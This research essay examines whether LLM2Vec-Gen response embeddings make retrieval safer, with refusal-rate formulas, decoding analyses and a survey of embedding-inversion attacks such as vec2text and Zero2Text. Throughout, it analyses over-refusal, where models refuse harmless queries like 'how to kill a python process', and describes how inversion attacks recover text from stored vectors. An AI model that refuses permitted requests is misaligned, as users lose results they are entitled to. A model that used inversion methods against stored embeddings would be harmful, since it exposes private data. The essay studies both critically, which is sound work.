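Response embedding can make a search safer only if the model would refuse the harmful request. If the model would comply, its answer is itself harmful, and the answer's vector will usually be closer to the harmful passages in a collection than the question's vector is. The method reduced harmful retrieval in all four Qwen-3 pairs, but it could increase harmful retrieval with a more compliant model, as one experiment by BehnamGhader and colleagues suggests.

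### Why a compliant answer helps the search

A request for a fraud tutorial shares the tutorial's subject, but a compliant answer also shares the tutorial's form and much of its content. In the example with three coordinates, such an answer would sit at the same point as the fraud guide, so its similarity to the guide would be 1, compared with 0.96 for the request. Its similarity to the legal-advice page would be 0.48 instead of 0.64. The guide ranks first either way in that small collection, but among millions of passages, the same shift could move a guide from twentieth place into the top five.

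*A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that HyDE can retrieve the right documents even when the answer it embeds contains factual errors. A model's incompetence therefore limits harm less in search than in chat. For example, a small model's instructions for breaking into a server might be useless, but their embedding could still retrieve instructions that work.

AdvBench-IR probably exaggerates the advantage of compliance, because Mistral wrote its harmful passages. A compliant backbone instructed to generate a relevant document would be doing almost the same writing task. People write real harmful pages for other reasons and in other styles, so the answer a model would write would match those pages less closely.

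### Training on another model's answers

In the main LLM2Vec-Gen results, each backbone wrote its own training answers. In an appendix to the revised paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues kept Qwen-3-4B as the backbone and varied which model wrote the answers and which teacher turned them into target vectors. When the smallest model, Qwen-3-0.6B, wrote the answers, the resulting embedders generally retrieved more harmful passages than the LLM2Vec embedders, which embed the question itself.

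This experiment is the best causal evidence so far that the training answers drive the safety effect, because it changes only the answers, whereas a response embedder and its teacher differ in many ways. The effect also goes in both directions. When the Qwen-3-4B embedder was trained on its own answers, it found matching passages for 8.3 points fewer of the harmful queries than its teacher did. When it was trained on answers from the 0.6B model, it found them for more of the harmful queries than its teacher did.

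The result also suggests that lost detail doesn't fully explain the original drop, though it may explain part of it. If response embedders found fewer harmful passages only because a few compression tokens can't hold all the details of an answer, the drop should appear no matter who wrote the answers.

General search ability doesn't explain the difference either. Every combination of answers and teacher beat the input baseline on the ten MTEB tasks, including the less safe combinations. Other changes of answers also had little effect on those tasks, with averages of 62.4 for the backbone's own answers, 62.0 for Qwen-3-8B's and 61.8 for Tulu's originals. A developer could therefore choose the training answers for safety and lose little ordinary performance. But a developer who monitored only ordinary performance could switch to a more compliant model's answers without noticing that the embedder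 had become less safe.

Freezing the backbone gave no protection here. Qwen-3-4B would still have refused exactly as often in a chat, but only the refusals in the training answers matter for search.

The natural explanation is that the 0.6B model complied with more of the harmful training requests, but BehnamGhader and colleagues don't report how often any of the models complied. A small model's answers may also differ in other ways, such as repeating more of the request's wording. That would make the embedder behave more like an input embedder and help it find passages that share words with the query.

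A cleaner experiment would take a single model's answers and change only the ones to harmful requests. One version of the training set would contain refusals for all of those requests, another for three-quarters of them, and so on down to none. If the refusals cause the effect, harmful retrieval should rise steadily as the share of refusals falls.

One of the main results is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. The 0.6B embedder also learned from the 0.6B model's answers, yet it scored 25.2% on AdvBench-IR, below its teacher's 31.5%. If those answers are compliant enough to make a 4B embedder less safe than an input embedder, we might expect them to do the same to a 0.6B one. Perhaps the smaller backbone captures only the broad subject of a compliant answer, which isn't enough to pick out the matching passage. Its lower score would then reflect lost detail rather than refusals.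 The lower score could also be due to chance, since the gap at this size was only three queries in the March version of the paper. Training the 0.6B embedder on the 4B model's answers would help decide between these explanations. If the larger model refuses more often and the refusals matter, the score should fall further.

### The break-even refusal rate

How often does a model have to refuse before response embedding makes a search safer? Let $r$ be the share of harmful queries that the model refuses, and let $h_0$ be the share for which an input embedder returns a matching harmful passage. For the response embedder, let $h_r$ be its success rate on the refused queries and $h_c$ its success rate on the queries with which the model complies. Its overall rate is then

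$$H=r\,h_r+(1-r)\,h_c$$

Response embedding is safer if $H<h_0$. As long as compliance leads to more harmful retrieval than refusal ($h_c>h_r$), this is the same as

$$r>\frac{h_c-h_0}{h_c-h_r}$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the input embedder succeeds on 50% of the harmful queries, and that the response embedder succeeds on 30% of the queries the model refuses and 70% of the others. The two embedders perform equally well when the model refuses (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 50%, of the queries. If the model refuses 90%, the response embedder's overall success rate is 34%, well below the input embedder's 50%. If the model refuses only 20%, the response embedder's rate is 62%.

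The break-even point depends heavily on the two success rates, as the other invented cases in this table show.

| Input embedder, $h_0$ | Refused, $h_r$ | Complied, $h_c$ | Break-even refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If refusals barely reduce retrieval, as in the row with 0.45, the model must refuse four out of five harmful queries to offset the ones it answers. If compliance gives no advantage over embedding the question ($h_c\le h_0$), any refusals make the search safer. If refused queries find harmful passages as often as the input embedder does, and complied-with queries find them more often, even refusing every request makes the search no safer than using the input embedder.

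The published results give only two of the five quantities. For the 8B pair, $h_0$ is 0.542 and $H$ is 0.45. With the invented rates of 0.30 and 0.70, the model would be refusing about 62% of the queries, above the break-even point of about 40%. Many other combinations of values fit the published results equally well.

Refusal rates vary enough between models to matter. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) gave unsafe requests in 44 categories to 56 models, and 27 of them fulfilled between 20% and 50%. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% and Llama-3-70b 35%. These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the rates differed widely even though all the models had been through broadly the same kind of scrutiny. Rates also differed by category, and in 8 of the 44 the average model fulfilled at least half of the requests. The same embedder could therefore be above the break-even point for weapons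 and below it for some milder kind of harm.

The formula is exact for a given model and set of queries, but it predicts the effect of changing $r$ only if $h_r$ and $h_c$ stay the same. They may change, because a model that becomes more cautious starts refusing borderline requests, and passages that answer those may be easier or harder to find than passages about bombs. The formula also gives every query the same weight, so a model could refuse 90% of harmful requests and look very safe by this measure while complying with the most dangerous 10%.

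### Answers between refusal and compliance

Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted chat models' replies to harmful questions and found a relatively large number that stayed on topic without refusing or giving harmful help. In one example, Phi-4 warns that intercepting network traffic without permission is illegal and then explains how to protect a network against it. A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched those of human annotators 85% of the time.

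Including these replies adds a term to the formula. If $s$ is the share of safe, on-topic replies and $h_s$ the success rate on those queries, then

$$H=r\,h_r+s\,h_s+(1-r-s)\,h_c$$

$h_s$ could be higher or lower than $h_r$. Advice on protecting a network resembles ordinary security guides, which could fill the top results if the collection has many of them. But such advice also has to describe the attack, so it may share more with an attack guide than a one-line refusal does.

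If a model refuses inconsistently, training can also give borderline requests vectors that lie between a refusal and a compliant answer. The training data may contain a refusal for one request and a full answer for a very similar one. If the added tokens encode both requests the same way, LLM2Vec-Gen's squared-distance loss is lowest when the embedder outputs the average of the two targets.

### When the passages become refusals too

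The refusals discussed so far were all responses to queries. But LLM2Vec-Gen also embeds each passage based on the summary the model would write of it, and the model might refuse to summarise a harmful passage. Developers who copy the usage example on BehnamGhader and colleagues' project page will also embed passages this way.

Two refusals about fraud resemble each other much more than a refusal resembles a fraud guide. With the vectors from the three-coordinate example, and a refusal to summarise the guide at the same point as the refusal to write one, the similarities between query and passage are:

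| | Model summarises the guide | Model refuses to summarise it |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers the query | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Model refuses the query | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A model that refused consistently would thus place the harmful query and the harmful passage close together, and the guide would rank above even the legal-advice page, at 0.96. The search would be safest if the model refused harmful queries but still summarised harmful passages. That combination is plausible, because summarising means processing text the user already has, which many models may treat as less harmful than writing it.

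But models don't always treat tasks leniently when the user supplies the text. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives an example of a model refusing a harmless translation request. The added tokens might also produce a refusal vector where the backbone would have written a summary. They were trained on requests in which harmful content often led to a refusal, and this training may have linked refusal to the content regardless of the task.

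The lower AdvBench-IR scores suggest that matching refusals don't dominate the results, but such matches could easily go undetected in the main score. If refusals of different requests are as similar in these embeddings as Zhao and colleagues found them to be inside a chat model, a refused query about hacking would be close to every passage the model declined to summarise, including those on drugs and fraud. The search might then return five harmful passages on the wrong subjects, which AdvBench-IR would count as a failure to find the right one. The share of queries that return any harmful passage would reveal the problem, if the collection also contains harmless text.

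One way to avoid it would be to embed only the queries with LLM2Vec-Gen and the passages with the teacher. This might make ordinary retrieval worse, and BehnamGhader and colleagues don't report results for this combination.

### Harmless queries that look harmful

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look harmful, which is known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. If the backbone refused to answer it, a response embedder would embed the refusal, and the search might return pages about animal cruelty instead of the right command.

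In a chat, the user would see the refusal and could rephrase the question. In a search, the user sees only the usual five passages and may conclude that the collection has nothing on the subject.

A similar break-even calculation applies to these queries. Suppose, again with invented values, that an input embedder finds a correct passage for 60% of them, while a response embedder finds one for 65% if the model answers the query but only 20% if it refuses. The response embedder is then better only if the model refuses fewer than (0.65 − 0.60) / (0.65 − 0.20), or about 11%, of the queries. A few wrong refusals could therefore cancel a modest gain in ordinary search.

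Models have fallen on both sides of such a threshold. *XSTest* (2023) tested models on safe prompts designed to look unsafe. An early version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Under the invented success rates, the response embedder would succeed on about 48% of the queries if it refused as often as Llama 2, and 62% if it refused as often as GPT-4. GPT-4's refusals came mostly from a few types of prompt, and it refused 52% of the safe questions about the private details of fictional characters. Searches on some subjects could therefore fail often even when a model's average refusal rate is low.

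Newer chat models do much better on tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated across six models. Over-refusal can still be common in less familiar settings. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gave spoken queries to models that take audio input, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless queries that sounded harmful. Refusal rates also changed noticeably with the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives the model. A prompt that asked for more scrutiny increased refusals in some models, had little effect in others, and sometimes reduced them. The instruction in front of a search query might have equally unpredictable effects. However, Qwen3-Omni is not one of the LLM2Vec-Gen backbones, and its refusal rate on spoken queries may be a poor guide to theirs on text.

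*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) is a closer match to search. It tests small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. They refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a criminal-law context, and claims of legal authority also increased refusals. The paper notes a similar finding from cybersecurity, where stating that the user had authorisation made refusals more likely. Courts and security teams have good reasons to search for material about crimes and attacks, and they often can't send confidential files to an outside service, so a small local model is a natural backbone for their search systems. An instruction meant to help, such as one explaining that the user is a prosecutor, might make the results worse.

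People in distress could also lose results they need. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention self-harm to a chatbot are usually expressing distress, not asking for help with hurting themselves. A bare refusal carries little information about where to find support, so embedding it could miss the pages that would help them. But embedding a reply that offers sympathy and suggests a helpline might lead to safer and more useful pages than embedding the query itself, which could match a description of despair with other descriptions of despair.

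Choosing the training answers gives some control over this. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) tries to reduce false refusals by having a model reflect on safety before answering. A response embedder that runs the backbone once can't write out a reflection, but its training answers could contain one. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer to a request about killing a neighbour's dog is a plain refusal, and the revised answer first mentions dealing with problem pets safely and legally. The revised answer's embedding would probably be closer to pages about dog behaviour, which might help solve the person's actual problem.

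The published LLM2Vec-Gen results don't include a test of over-refusal. Few MTEB queries look harmful, so a drop on those would hardly change the average MTEB score. MTEB does include a set of questions about the Unix operating system, where "kill" is the standard command for stopping a program, so comparing the teacher and the response embedder on those questions would be an easy first test. A fuller test would pair harmless queries that look harmful with passages that answer them, and run both embedders on these pairs and on AdvBench-IR.

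### Refusals in written query expansion

Systems that write an answer before searching have the same problem, and more of them are in use. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) reviews several, including HyDE and Query2Doc, which appends the model's text to the original query. It argues that these methods have no mechanism specifically for counteracting misleading generated text. The paper focuses on medical searches, where a model may settle on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, but a refusal can mislead a search in the same way.

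HyDE relies on averaging to cancel out errors, which works when the generated documents contain different mistakes, such as different wrong dates. If the model refuses every time, averaging doesn't help because the refusals all pull the average in the same direction. Query2Doc keeps the user's own words next to the refusal, and HyDE can include the query's vector in its average. Both measures would help someone looking for a fraud tutorial as much as someone who wants to stop a Python process.

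No study seems to have counted how often refusals end up in expanded queries. Operators of these systems could easily count them, because the refusals are in plain text. When one occurs, they could also search with the original query if a separate check finds that query harmless, or tell the user that the system declined the search. A response embedder writes no text, so its operator would first have to detect the refusal in the vector or decode the vector.

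## Decoding embeddings back into text

BehnamGhader and colleagues designed LLM2Vec-Gen so that its backbone can turn the embedder's internal vectors back into readable text. They use the decoded text to argue that the embeddings of harmful queries represent refusals, and the harmful queries in their printed examples do decode into refusals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the backbone is itself safety-trained and might produce a refusal even if the vectors encode only the harmful request. The decoded text also comes from vectors that the search never uses.

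### Three ways to read the added tokens

An ordinary prompt enters a language model as a series of token vectors. A soft prompt replaces these with vectors that don't represent particular words. To decode a query, LLM2Vec-Gen uses the ten vectors from its first projection layer, $p^1,\ldots,p^{10}$, as a soft prompt for the same frozen backbone, without including the query. The backbone then generates text from them one token at a time, as it would in a chat.

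The reconstruction loss trains the vectors for decoding. But in training the backbone predicts each word from the correct preceding words, while in decoding it continues from its own output, so one wrong word near the start can spoil the rest.

The logit lens, a technique that a researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, doesn't generate any text. A language model ends with a matrix $W$ that turns a hidden state $h$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

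$$z=Wh$$

The logit lens applies this matrix to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. BehnamGhader and colleagues apply it to the final-layer hidden state of each compression token and look at the top five. For a final-layer state, this is the same calculation the model uses to predict its next token.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares a hidden state with other hidden states instead of single vocabulary words. It first runs a large collection of sentences through a language model and stores every token's hidden state at several layers. It then retrieves the stored states most similar to the state being examined, along with the sentences they came from. The method was designed for the parts of an image that a language model processes. In the paper's example, one such part matches the word "clocks" in the sentence "stone tower with gold clocks".

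Three of the LatentLens researchers also worked on LLM2Vec-Gen. BehnamGhader and colleagues built their collection of text from 150,000 of the answers that Qwen-3-8B had written for training, the queries they were studying, and the model's answers to those queries.

The three methods read the computation at two points, and none of them reads the vector used for search.

| Method | What it reads | Output |
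|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | the ten vectors after the first projection layer, $p^k$ | a text |
| Logit lens | the ten hidden states before that layer, $h^k$ | single words |
| LatentLens | the same ten hidden states | stored passages |

### What the harmful queries decode into

BehnamGhader and colleagues print two harmful queries decoded with the 8B version. The request for a video tutorial on committing fraud becomes "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", followed by a statement that sharing tutorials on fraud or identity theft is against the law. The request for malicious code to steal sensitive information from a website becomes the same refusal, followed by a warning that writing or distributing malware is illegal and unethical. Harmless questions decode into answers. For example, the question about polar bears becomes a passage about the Arctic, Canada, Greenland and Russia.

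The logit lens gives these words for the same queries:

| Query | Words listed |
|---|---|
| Video tutorial on committing fraud | illegal, laws, I, fraud, committing, fraudulent |
| Malicious code to steal information from a website | security, I, illegal, website, phishing, laws, sensitive |
| Where polar bears live | Arctic, snow, ice, habitats, bears, polar |
| What disk cleanup means | space, temporary, files, system, cleanup, disk |

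With LatentLens, the stored passages nearest to the harmful queries are refusals, some of them on other topics. The passages nearest to harmless queries are mostly answers on the same subject or a closely related one. For example, the question about disk cleanup matches explanations of Windows Disk Cleanup and CCleaner, a different program for the same job.

### How often the decoded text makes sense

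BehnamGhader and colleagues also decoded queries from three datasets, apparently 100 from each, with the 4B version and with a version trained without the reconstruction loss. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each decoded text was a valid continuation of its query. The last column gives the average on MTEB-Lite, their name for the ten MTEB tasks they use for ablations.

| Version | AskUbuntu | NaturalQuestions | AdvBench-IR | MTEB-Lite |
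|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 83% | 81% | 83% | 67.9 |
| Alignment loss only | 1% | 0% | 0% | 67.5 |

(The MTEB-Lite scores are from the revised paper. The March version gave 62.4 and 62.1 for the same comparison.)

Without the reconstruction loss, the decoded text is unrelated to the query. The question about polar bears becomes a passage on the Battle of the Somme, and a question about what artificial intelligence is becomes a puzzle about pairs of numbers whose sum is divisible by four. The model trained without this loss is still almost as good at ordinary embedding tasks, so its vectors must contain the information those tasks need, but in a form the backbone can't decode.

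The near-zero rates also show that the judge doesn't accept every text. But "valid continuation" is a loose standard, because a text can continue a query sensibly and still get the facts or even the subject wrong. For example, one of the 4B version's decoded texts describes polar bears as "puzzle bears" that live in the Arctic and have thick fur.

The errors are worse for questions that combine several facts. One is about the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. When asked directly, Qwen-3-4B names the University of Kansas and gives a title for the song, but the embedding from the same model decodes into a statement that the University of Florida's mascot is the Gator. A question about a season of the Colorado Buffaloes, a college football team, becomes a text about the Kansas State Wildcats. The question about the television version of *Snatch* decodes into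 *Sweeney Todd* in the March version of the paper and *Doctor Who* in the revised version. Texts decoded from the 8B model's embeddings keep Kansas and Colorado but replace *Snatch* with *The Sopranos*.

In the Kansas case, the backbone identified which university the question meant, so the name was lost somewhere between its hidden states and the decoded text. The decoded text keeps only the general topic, such as an American university and its traditions.

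A refusal can survive this loss of detail much better than a factual answer can. For a convincing refusal, the vectors need to encode little more than that the model should refuse and the rough topic of the request. Often even the topic is unnecessary, because a bare apology is a valid continuation of almost any harmful request. The 83% on AdvBench-IR would be more informative with a shuffled control, in which the judge sees each harmful query with the text decoded from a different one. If the rate stayed near 80%, the judge would mostly be recognising refusals in general. On NaturalQuestions, the same shuffle should bring the rate close to zero.

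The 83% could include compliant answers as well as refusals, since a decoded tutorial would also be a valid continuation of a request for one. BehnamGhader and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two. The 4B version retrieved a matching harmful passage in its top five results for 42.5% of all 520 queries. If the 100 judged queries are typical, at least 25.5% of queries (83 + 42.5 − 100) both decoded into a valid continuation and retrieved the matching harmful passage. We would learn a lot about how LLM2Vec-Gen works if we knew whether those texts were refusals that failed to prevent the harmful retrieval or compliant answers that helped it.

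### Who is refusing?

Suppose the ten vectors for the fraud query contained only a compressed version of the request and no refusal. The backbone is a safety-trained chat model, so it would refuse when given a soft prompt that encoded a request for a fraud tutorial. The decoded text would look the same as if the vectors had contained the refusal.

The examples therefore do little to separate the two explanations. Say that both seem equally likely beforehand, that a stored refusal always decodes into a refusal, and that a stored request does so 95% of the time because the backbone nearly always refuses it. After one decoded refusal, the probability that the vectors contain a refusal is

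$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.51$$

and after two it is about 0.53.

The same problem affects harmless queries. If the backbone recovered the question about polar bears from the vectors, it would answer it. A high validity rate therefore can't show that an embedding represents the answer rather than the question.

BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that the decoded refusals could appear whether the vectors encode the input or the response. They use the logit lens to distinguish the two because it does not require the model to answer again. They take the appearance of words like "security" and "illegal", rather than the query's harmful content, to show that the embedding encodes the refusal.

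The paper's own word lists only partly fit this. For the fraud query, "fraud", "committing" and "fraudulent" come from the request, as do "website" and "sensitive" for the malicious code query. "Phishing" appears in neither the query nor the printed part of the refusal. It is a common way to steal sensitive information through a website, so it may have more to do with carrying out the request than with refusing it.

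"Illegal" and "laws" aren't in the queries, but they don't necessarily come from a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal inside chat models, so a model could represent a request as illegal and still comply. A model answering a harmless question about how courts punish fraud would presumably also produce "illegal", "laws" and "fraud". The word "I" may be better evidence of refusal, because both decoded refusals begin with it and the harmless queries' lists don't include it. But it isn't conclusive, because Qwen-3-8B also began its reply to the request for a monologue on forced retirement with "I", then wrote the monologue.

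The evidence is also selective, because ten compression tokens with five words each give up to 50 words per query, and the researchers print only the six or seven they consider meaningful. A fairer test would use all the words for all 520 queries and apply a rule fixed in advance to count how many are typical of refusals and how many relate to the request. Harmless questions about crime would make a good comparison group.

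LatentLens gives better evidence for a refusal, mainly because some of the neighbours are refusals on other topics. A hidden state that contained only the request for a fraud tutorial should be most similar to other text about fraud. It would be less likely to resemble a refusal about something else unless it also contained something common to refusals. The collection also included the original queries, but BehnamGhader and colleagues report that the queries weren't the closest matches.

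But the collection held at least 150,000 answers and only the few queries under study, and an answer of several hundred tokens offers far more possible matches than a query of a dozen. For most harmful requests in the training data, the collection included only the answers. If Qwen-3-8B refused most of those requests, the nearest matches to a hidden state about harmful activity in general would be mostly refusals, whatever else the state contained. Adding the harmful training requests, and some compliant answers from a model that doesn't refuse, would give the lookup alternatives to refusals.

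LatentLens matches can also be hard to interpret. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeated the method on image tokens and found that the closest tokens were often fragments of words, such as "ing", which the researchers had to expand to "rendering" using the stored sentence. For the refusals, this means a whole passage can appear as a neighbour because of one small piece of it. The researchers' own method did as well as LatentLens or better in all four models they tried, as judged by a language model.

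The vectors quite possibly contain both the request and the refusal. The alignment loss makes it unlikely that they contain only the request, but neither loss penalises leftover information about the request, as long as the last projection layer can filter it out. In the 4B version, the ten vectors have 25,600 coordinates in total, which is plenty of room for a short request and the gist of a refusal.

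### The search uses a different vector

LLM2Vec-Gen decodes text from the ten vectors $p^1,\ldots,p^{10}$. For search, it uses $\hat e$, which it computes from those vectors with the second projection layer and an average. In the usage example on BehnamGhader and colleagues' project page, the encoding function returns both the search embedding and a block with one vector per compression token. The example discards the search embedding and passes the block to the function that generates text. The notes for version 0.1.3 of their software package contain the same example.

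The last two steps can remove information, and averaging always removes some. For example, with no projection layer and two vectors instead of ten, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as the pair (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The backbone would receive two different soft prompts and might write two different texts, but the search would treat the queries as identical. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) also points out that, for embedders in general, a text is harder to recover from the pooled vector because pooling isn't one-to-one.

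This could help or harm safety. If $p^1,\ldots,p^{10}$ contain both the request and the refusal, the last layer might pass on mainly the refusal, which would make the search vector safer than its source. It might instead pass on mainly the subject, fraud, which a refusal and a tutorial share, and the decoded text would be the same in either case.

The version trained without the reconstruction loss produces search vectors that work well, although the vectors behind them decode into nonsense, so search quality and decodability are only loosely connected. BehnamGhader and colleagues don't give an AdvBench-IR score for this version. If it retrieved as few harmful passages as the full version, the safety effect wouldn't depend on decodable refusals. A higher number would suggest that the reconstruction loss improves safety in a way the ordinary embedding tasks don't measure.

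Because of this separation, an operator who stores only the search vectors can't use this function to decode them later. To catch refusals, the operator would have to decode the ten vectors while processing the query, though the first few words would often be enough. Who is refusing matters less here, because a decoded refusal is a warning sign under either explanation. But asking the backbone the question in plain text would also reveal a refusal, without the losses from compression.

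### What inversion recovers from ordinary embeddings

Other researchers decode embeddings with a separate text generator instead of the model that produced them, although they still need access to that model or a set of texts paired with their embeddings. They call this embedding inversion and usually study it as a privacy threat, since companies often store embeddings on the assumption that nobody can read them. These methods try to recover the input text from the single search vector, so they are directly relevant to whether an embedding still contains a harmful request.

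The best-known method is vec2text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023). It uses two models, both versions of T5, an older Google language model. The first turns the embedding into an initial guess at the text. The second takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a better guess. Vec2text repeats this step, embedding each new guess to compare it with the target. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

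*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reran some of these experiments. With a single correction step, its scores were mostly slightly lower than the original ones.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for three embedders: a commercial one from OpenAI, a commercial one from Mistral, and GTR-base, an older open model. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, with up to five correction steps. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

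| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The instructions are the closest match to the queries in AdvBench-IR. The request for malicious code, for instance, is 68 characters long, within the range Elaasar and Lopes tested. AdvBench queries also tend to follow a few patterns, such as asking for a tutorial or a set of instructions. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that such repetitive phrasing may have made the health-related instructions easier to recover, though they didn't test this.

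It may also have made them easier to guess. A decoder that has learned how requests usually begin can fill in much of the text without using the vector. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the decoder with shuffled embeddings or with none, so their results don't show how much of the text came from the vector and how much from guessing. But guessing alone is unlikely to produce exact matches on a quarter of varied instructions, and that figure excludes many texts that the decoder got nearly right.

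Vec2text needs one to five million training examples for each embedder, according to *ALGEN* (2025), which reduces the requirement to a few. ALGEN trains a text generator on public data for the attacker's own embedding space, then learns a linear map from the target's space into the attacker's. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) doesn't train a decoder for each embedder, and reports recovering key semantic information from several embedders. Zero2Text, a 2026 method described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), doesn't need any leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A language model proposes candidate sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

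Zero2Text would run into the decoder problem again if its candidates came from a safety-trained chat model. That model might not propose the harmful request that would match best, so the request would seem to be missing from the vector. Vec2text doesn't have this weakness because it uses T5, which isn't a chat model and wasn't trained to refuse requests.

These results make it very likely that an ordinary input embedding of a harmful request still contains the request, often in enough detail to recover its wording. This fits the AdvBench-IR results, since a search can only find the matching passage if the vector encodes what the user wants. The conclusion is still an inference, though, because Elaasar and Lopes included no category of harmful requests, and GTR-base isn't built on a safety-trained chat model.

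Recovering the request from a response embedding would be harder to interpret. The decoded refusal of the fraud query mentions tutorials on how to commit fraud, so a reader could roughly guess the request. Even an embedding that represented this refusal perfectly would reveal the request, so a vector can carry recoverable harmful intent without pointing towards a harmful passage.

### Tests with a decoder that doesn't refuse

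The most direct way to find out who is refusing is to change the decoder. Researchers could take the ten vectors from the original LLM2Vec-Gen and give them to a copy of Qwen-3-8B that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They could also do the reverse, building LLM2Vec-Gen on the compliant copy and decoding with the original model. The two explanations predict different texts:

| Model that computes the vectors | Model that decodes them | If the vectors contain the answer | If they contain the request |
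|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | refusal | refusal |
| refuses | complies | refusal | tutorial |
| complies | refuses | tutorial | refusal |
| complies | complies | tutorial | tutorial |

The published examples all belong to the first row, where the predictions are the same. Examples from the second row would be the most useful. A refusal in the third row would be hard to interpret, because the original model might stop partway through a harmful text even if the vectors contained one.

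The second row needs two controls. The first is to check that the copy still decodes harmless queries about as well as the original, because fine-tuning might change how it processes soft prompts. The second is to check that the copy can still write a refusal, because fine-tuning might have removed that ability. The researchers could test this by embedding a written refusal with an instruction to repeat it, then seeing whether the copy decodes it correctly.

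A harmless version of this test may be possible with models that BehnamGhader and colleagues have already trained. In one ablation, they trained the 4B version on the Tulu dataset's original answers instead of the backbone's own. Tulu's answer to the request for a French toast video opens with an apology, while Qwen-3-8B's is a script. If the 4B backbone also writes a script when asked directly, the test could use the Tulu-trained version to decode similar requests for videos. An apology would have to come from the vectors, because the backbone wouldn't produce one by itself, while a script would suggest that the backbone had read the request and answered it again.

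None of this would reveal what the search vector contains. To find out, researchers could train vec2text on the embedding teacher, using ordinary texts and many requests and refusals. LLM2Vec-Gen is trained to place its search vectors in the teacher's space, so the decoder should work on them too. If the embedding of the fraud query decoded to an apology, the refusal would have come from the search vector, not from any safety training in T5. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 32 hours on five processors to train the decoder for GTR-base. A larger embedder would take longer, but the smallest Qwen-3 teacher would be enough for a first attempt.

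Another check takes less compute and needs no decoder. For each harmful query, the teacher can embed three texts: the request, the backbone's written refusal, and a compliant answer from another model. One then compares these embeddings with LLM2Vec-Gen's search vector to see which is closest. Averaged over the 520 queries, the similarities would show roughly how much of the refusal reaches the search. Computing them would probably take less than an hour once the answers exist.

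One could test whether details of the request also remain by using requests that get the same refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's reply to the request for the retirement monologue doesn't mention retirement, and it would fit thousands of other requests. When the backbone gives two requests exactly the same reply, a perfect response embedder would give them the same vector. If a simple classifier could still distinguish a request about hacking from one about poison by their vectors, the difference would have to come from the requests themselves.
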